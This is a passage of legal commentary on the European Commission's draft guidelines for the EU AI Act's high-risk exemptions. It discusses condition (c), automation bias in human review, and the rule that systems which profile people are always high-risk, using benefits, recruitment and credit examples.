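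The Commission sets three limits. First, the human must have completed every necessary step of the assessment. Second, the system may only make comparisons afterwards, and may not infer criteria from earlier decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. Third, the human review must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to consider the elements of the original assessment together with the system's result, and the system has to flag and explain each discrepancy. The system may not alter the inputs or the underlying reasoning.

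The limit on inferring criteria is difficult to apply to software. A system needs some measure of similarity to detect that a decision departs from what the office did in similar cases, and many systems will learn that measure from past decisions, which is inferring criteria in the ordinary sense. Paragraph 101 forbids inferring criteria "and" proposing a new assessment, so a provider can reasonably argue that a system may infer criteria if it doesn't then propose a new assessment.

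Even then, some flags come close to a proposal. If an office can only grant or refuse, a reviewer who sees a refusal flagged as unusual can infer that the system predicted a grant. With exam grades, however, a flag can show that a mark is unusual without showing what it should have been. For yes-or-no decisions, a provider would be safer showing the earlier cases and the facts on which they differ, without a score for how wrong the decision looks.

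### The benefits audit, from flag to decision

The draft's main example for condition (c) is a system that analyses eligibility checks completed by public officials. The European Commission would allow it for quality assurance and reporting, as long as it does not propose outcomes on live cases or evaluate staff performance. The draft describes the steps only briefly, but an invented case shows how they could work.

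An official refuses a housing benefit claim because the applicant spent three months abroad, records the reasons and closes the assessment. At the end of the month, the audit system compares the refusal with earlier decisions. It finds 50 claims in which the applicant was away for a similar time and the file contained a medical certificate. The office granted 46 of them. The system flags the refusal, lists the 50 cases and shows that this file also contains a certificate.

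A reviewer then reads the application, the certificate and the official's reasons in the original file alongside the comparison. If the certificate covers only two weeks, the refusal stands. If the official overlooked it, the office would reopen the claim under its national rules. The law might also have no medical exception, which would make the refusal right and the 46 grants wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the flag would miss that, because the system measures consistency, not legal correctness.

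Small changes to the product would end the exemption:

- showing the comparison to the official before they decide the claim;
- adding "grant" or an estimated entitlement to the flag;
- suspending or starting payments automatically when a decision deviates;
- applying what the system learned from past decisions to new claims.

Timing can also be a problem, even if the software stays the same. If the applicant has appealed, the first assessment is complete but a second is under way, and a flag sent to the appeals officer would inform the second. The provider's instructions should therefore exclude pending appeals from the audit. But an audit can run while a wider procedure continues. The Commission accepts that a tool used before recruitment is finished could in principle fall under (c), so it seems that only the assessment the system checks has to be complete.

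The audit can also miss long-standing unfairness. If an office has unfairly refused one group of applicants for years, those refusals are the pattern, and the system will flag an official who starts granting the group's claims. Condition (c) also covers detecting the pattern itself, so a provider can add reports that compare outcomes across groups, though none of the three limits requires this.

### Whether reviewers will really review

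The exemption under (c) depends on reviewers not simply following the flag, but automation bias can be strong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In 12 cases the suggestion was deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose correctly 82% and 46% of the time, respectively.

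The radiologists in the mammography study saw the suggestion while they were forming their opinion, which condition (c) does not allow for the original assessment. Fogliato and colleagues tested the order directly in *Who Goes First?* (2022), in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings were less likely to agree with it. This supports the requirement of a completed assessment, but they also agreed less often when the tool was right. An official who reviews their own decision may likewise dismiss a correct flag. A colleague from quality assurance has no earlier answer to defend, but sees the flag before forming an opinion and so is closer to the position of the mammography radiologists.

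Results from public administration are more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The last experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. People may also defer equally to experts and algorithms without checking either carefully.

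None of these experiments tested reviewers with a daily quota who were checking flags on finished benefit decisions. Reviewers in that setting could also fail in the opposite way. If most flags turn out to be harmless, they may start to close them unread. The evidence gives reason to doubt that requiring review in the manual is enough, but it doesn't show how often reviews under condition (c) would fail. A provider could measure this by mixing unflagged decisions and deliberately false flags into the reviewers' work and checking how often they notice. It could also have reviewers record their own view of the file before they see the comparison.

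The Act does little to make any of this happen. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies to exempt systems, so condition (c) relies on proper review while removing the rules that would support it. A benefits office that let flags change decisions automatically could become a provider under Article 25. If its reviewers instead approved each flag within seconds, the office would probably not have changed the system's intended purpose, and it is much less clear what an authority could do under the Act.

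## The rule that profiling is always high-risk

The last sentence of Article 6(3) overrides all four conditions. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, a listed system that profiles people is "always" high-risk. This applies however little the profile affects the decision. A benefits audit under condition (c) may therefore compare officials' decisions, but it loses the exemption if it starts to assess the officials themselves.

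The profiling rule only removes an exemption, so it has no effect on systems outside Annex III. A car insurer that sets premiums by how each customer drives is profiling its customers, but the insurance entry in Annex III covers only life and health insurance. The European Commission's draft guidelines also exclude from the list a tool that jobseekers use to rank vacancies by their own skills and experience, although an employer's tool that did similar matching would be high-risk. The credit scoring entry expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, many of which profile applicants.

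### The definition and its three elements

Article 3(52) of the Act adopts the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which is any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, in particular to analyse or predict their performance at work, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements.

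In paragraph 110 of the draft, the European Commission breaks the definition into three required elements: automated processing, personal data and the aim of evaluating personal aspects. It takes them from the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018) by the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, then the joint advisory group of the EU's data protection authorities.

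An AI system always meets the first element, automated processing. The GDPR refers to "any form" of automated processing, and the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party concludes that human involvement does not necessarily exclude an activity from the definition. A provider therefore cannot avoid the profiling rule just by adding a human reviewer.

The second element leaves more room for exemption. In the employment chapter, the European Commission exempts a system that audits past hiring decisions for bias, partly because it works on anonymised data. The data must be anonymous in practice, though, and removing recruiters' names achieves little in a firm that has only two. In the law enforcement chapter, the Commission does not consider it profiling to assess the terrorism threat level for a whole district, because the assessment concerns no particular person. Applying a group profile to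 an individual would be profiling.

Most disputes will concern the third element. According to paragraph 112, an evaluation always includes "a form of prediction, assessment or judgement". Since these are alternatives, a system can profile people without predicting anything. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party notes that the Council of Europe recommendation that inspired the GDPR definition excludes processing without inference, and that the GDPR does not follow it exactly. It is therefore risky for a provider to argue that its software only compares known facts if the comparison ends in a judgement about someone.

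The four conditions depend on what the provider intends the system to do, whereas the profiling rule applies where the system "performs" profiling. The definition of profiling itself includes an aim, and in paragraph 111 the European Commission considers whether the provider intends the system to evaluate people, so the word "performs" probably doesn't make the provider's intention irrelevant. The difference in wording still matters if a system visibly scores people but its manual calls it a filing tool, since the provider would struggle to explain what else the scores are for.

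### Classifying people and evaluating them

Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party gives the example of a business that groups its customers by age or gender to get a statistical overview, without predicting or concluding anything about an individual. The European Commission adopts this reasoning in paragraph 112, where the answer again depends on the purpose of the classification. A benefits office is not profiling when it counts claims by age group for its annual report, but it is profiling if it uses the same age groups to estimate how long each claimant will stay out of work.

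Software that applies a legal rule to a known characteristic is harder to classify. Suppose a pension starts at 67 and a program marks every applicant below that age. The program reaches a conclusion about each applicant that affects their rights. The Working Party's example of speeding fines is the best guide. A fine based only on a speed camera's evidence does not necessarily involve profiling, but it would if the authority monitored someone's driving habits over time and based the amount on an assessment of those habits. By analogy, comparing one established fact with a fixed threshold should not count as profiling. The pension program may still fail the four conditions, because it comes very close to deciding eligibility.

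The European Commission's examples show that an exempt system can process even sensitive data. One system tells the commander at an emergency site where the casualties are and what their body temperature is. The GDPR's definition of profiling lists both location and health, but the system only presents the facts and leaves triage to people. An interview scheduler may also record that a candidate needs a sign language interpreter, because it uses this information to arrange the interview, not to judge the candidate.

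This also helps classify the migration tool that extracts location data from a phone. If it only lists every recorded place and time, it probably does not evaluate anyone. If it labels one address as the person's likely home, it draws a conclusion about their movements and is profiling. A tool that joins the points into a route is a borderline case, and the final guidelines should explain why this does not count as analysing movements under the definition.

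### Profiling without an automated decision

Profiling and automated decision-making can each occur without the other, though they are often confused. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party describes a bank that considers a borrower's credit score before a person decides on the mortgage, which involves profiling but not a solely automated decision. A speeding fine based purely on speed camera evidence is an automated decision that need not involve profiling. The profiling rule in Article 6(3) of the AI Act depends only on whether a system profiles people, so an Annex III system that does so is high-risk even if Article 22 does not apply.

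The Court of Justice dealt with both concepts in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated the probability that a loan applicant would repay, and a bank had refused the loan. The Court held that calculating such a score is profiling, and that the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. It rejected the view that the score merely prepared the bank's decision, because that view would leave a gap in legal protection.

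That reasoning is useful for the AI Act, although the Court was not interpreting it. After SCHUFA, it is clear that the scoring is profiling, so a provider of scoring software cannot rely on condition (d) by arguing that the software only prepares a decision someone else takes. This is true even if the bank gives the score little weight, which matters only under Article 22 of the GDPR.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. The judgment concerns the right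 of access and adds little to the definition of profiling, but such explanations could become evidence against a provider who has claimed that its system does not evaluate anyone. A score used to decide who gets telephone services also falls within Annex III, since the European Commission counts telecommunications among essential private services.

### Goods, recruiters and teachers

The European Commission gives customs software as an example of a system that does no profiling. The software assesses the risk that incoming goods break the rules, using data such as the container number, description, route and payment method. The data concern the businesses behind the goods, but the software evaluates consignments, not people.

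The example illustrates the definition better than the rule, because the Commission says elsewhere in the draft that customs systems for ordinary administrative checks fall outside the law enforcement part of Annex III, so this one would not normally need an exemption. The Commission also acknowledges that some customs systems use an importer's past irregularities or criminal record. Such a system may well profile an importer who is a sole trader, since sole traders count as natural persons. Even then, it would be high-risk only if its purpose fell within Annex III, for instance because the authority used it to assess the risk that a particular person would commit a crime.

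In the recruitment example, a company uses a system to find deviations from its earlier hiring decisions while recruitment is still under way. The system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The Commission accepts that condition (c) could apply, but denies the exemption because the system profiles the recruiters. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) reads the example the same way. The rule therefore protects anyone the system evaluates, not only the applicants. This is sensible because recruiters are employees too, and Annex III separately covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

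However, the draft is unclear about what makes the system profile the recruiter. The European Commission's assessment refers to evaluating "the recruiter's decisions and their personal characteristics". If evaluating the decisions were enough, the rule would conflict with Recital 53, whose example for condition (c) is a system that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. The grades a named teacher gives are information about that teacher, and grading is part of their performance at work. On a broad reading of the definition, the system would therefore profile the teacher, and the legislature's only example of condition (c) could never be exempt.

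The legislature can hardly have intended that, so evaluating a decision must differ from evaluating the person who made it. A system may report that an essay received an unusually low grade, but it may not conclude that the teacher is harsh, unreliable or biased against a group of students. The Commission seems to take this view, since it says the benefits audit is not profiling as long as the system does not evaluate staff performance, for example for an annual appraisal.

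The distinction is slight in practice, because a school that counts each teacher's flags at the end of the year has a crude performance score. A provider can reduce the risk by attaching flags to grades rather than names, leaving out totals per teacher, and forbidding use in appraisals. Students also need protection, because a system that detects an odd grade by predicting what a particular student should have received is evaluating that student. Comparing the distribution of grades across classes would avoid this, though it would miss many individual errors.

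### How much of Annex III the rule closes

Some uses listed in Annex III are profiling almost by definition. The clearest case is point 6(e), which covers the profiling of people in the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes. A system that does this can never be exempt. The European Commission gives three examples of systems that assess who may become a victim of crime, including domestic violence and human trafficking, and refuses the exemption to all three because they profile people. It also refuses the exemption, for the same reason, to an AI system that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending.

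The law enforcement chapter still leaves some clerical tools exempt. One checks whether a probation officer has completed every field of a risk assessment form, and another gathers and pre-sorts convictions and reports for a case file. Both handle information about a person's past behaviour without assessing it. Software that tests whether video evidence is a deepfake is still high-risk, but evaluating the video does not make it profiling. Software that assesses a witness's credibility evaluates the witness's reliability, which is one of the aspects named in the GDPR.

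Credit scoring is even harder to exempt. The Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay, which closely matches the economic situation, reliability and behaviour in the definition of profiling. Its chapters on credit and insurance contain no examples of exempt systems. A program that only turned payslips into text could probably still qualify under condition (a), but one that assessed creditworthiness or insurance risk could not. That includes programs that set health insurance premiums by risk group, at least once the insurer assigns a particular customer to a group.

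In employment, the listed uses include allocating tasks by personal traits and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. These overlap heavily with the definition of profiling. The Commission also says that targeted job advertising that relies on profiling is always high-risk. But its exempted examples are quite varied:

- checking a lawyer's bar membership against the official register;
- sending applicants an acknowledgement with the right name and pronouns;
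- compiling attendance records into monthly reports;
- polishing the language of promotion reports that managers have finished.

The profiling rule excludes fewer systems by itself than this overlap suggests. The Commission describes 14 high-risk systems in its employment chapter, but it expressly gives profiling as the reason for refusing the exemption in only one case, a background check on applicants. For most of the others, it relies on the nature of the task or its influence on the decision, or does not discuss the exemption. Software that evaluates people will usually fail conditions (a) and (d) regardless of the profiling rule.

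The rule matters more under conditions (b) and (c), where the system is used after a person has done the work and may otherwise have a stronger case for exemption. Examples include the recruiter case and the tool that analyses a student's keystrokes after a proctor suspects cheating, since that tool evaluates the student's behaviour.

### One recruitment tool in four versions

A single product shows where the rule starts to apply. Suppose a company receives applications for several jobs and buys software to handle them:

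| Version | Does it profile applicants? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Copies fields from CVs into a database | No | Exempt |
| Sorts applications by the vacancy named | No | Exempt |
| Matches skills to a job description | Yes | High-risk |
| Ranks the candidates | Yes | High-risk |

The first version copies degrees, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search. The European Commission exempts a tool of this kind. It calls the task narrow and procedural, which is the wording of condition (a), but cites condition (d), so the provider should document both. To stay exempt, the software must record only what the CV contains. If it estimated each applicant's "leadership potential" and stored the result in another field, it would be profiling.

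The second version puts each application in the folder for the job the applicant named. This resembles the school software that sorts applications by level, and condition (a) should cover it. If the applicant named no job and the software chose the most suitable one, it would be assessing the applicant and would belong with the third version.

The third version compares each CV with the job description and reports, for example, that the applicant meets eight of ten requirements. This count is meant to show how well the applicant could do the job, even if the provider says that the system only counts matching terms. The Commission names a person's "ability to perform a task" as something that profiling evaluates. In paragraph 253, it also treats assessing a candidate's fit with the selection criteria as high-risk, so the system would probably not qualify for the exemption even without the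 profiling rule.

A tool that checks a single formal requirement is more likely to be exempt. The bar membership tool reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and staff handle any problems. By contrast, the Commission refuses the exemption to a sourcing tool that shortlists candidates by criteria such as years of experience, technical skills and education. The Commission does not explain how many facts a tool may check before the result becomes an assessment of the candidate. The number probably matters less than whether the tool combines the facts to assess who is suitable.

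The fourth version ranks the candidates and is plainly high-risk. The European Commission gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system on its overview page for the Act. That phrase describes the fourth version well, but it could mislead a provider of the second. If a provider sells all four functions as one integrated product, the whole product is high-risk.

### The dispute over breadth

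In its response to the draft, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warns that one finding of profiling may make every AI system in a linked setup high-risk, even though agents from different vendors now often work together. It wants companies to be able to rely on their own assessment if they honestly document how their components interact, and to face penalties only for deliberate misrepresentation.

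The chamber is right about closely integrated systems. If one agent scores applicants and another schedules interviews according to the scores, they form one system that profiles people. But under the draft, separable components connected to a profiling tool remain eligible for the exemption, so a scheduler that receives only names and free time slots should qualify. The final guidelines could clarify much of this with an example involving two vendors.

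The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry also wants to exempt emotion recognition in call centres when companies use it only for aggregate statistics, service quality or training, and not for decisions about individuals. The Act does not allow so broad an exemption. Freshfields reports that the draft lists a system that measures customers' satisfaction from their voices as emotion recognition. Such a system normally has to infer how each caller feels before it can produce an average. This differs from the example of grouping customers by age for statistics, which a provider might cite, because the business already knows the customers' ages and infers nothing. The profiling rule also contains no exception for profiles that do not influence decisions.

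Digital rights groups have concentrated more on the exemption as a whole. According to CADE, CDT Europe asked the Commission to improve legal certainty by clarifying when the exemption applies and avoiding readings of Annex III that are too broad or too narrow. Legal certainty is also a good argument for a strict profiling rule. Providers assess their own systems and have a lot of freedom in interpreting words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". Profiling, by contrast, has an established definition that data protection authorities already apply, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, has endorsed the 2018 guidelines. A company that tells customers in its privacy notice that it profiles them would find it hard to deny this to a market surveillance authority.

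Some systems can still qualify for the exemption under the profiling rule, because tools that copy, translate, schedule or file can handle a lot of personal data without evaluating anyone. Most of the Commission's exempted examples are of this kind. The rule would become too broad if authorities treated every check on a person's work as profiling, because condition (c) would then cover almost nothing. The Commission can prevent that by stating in the recruiter example that evaluating the recruiters' characteristics, not comparing their decisions, rules out the exemption.
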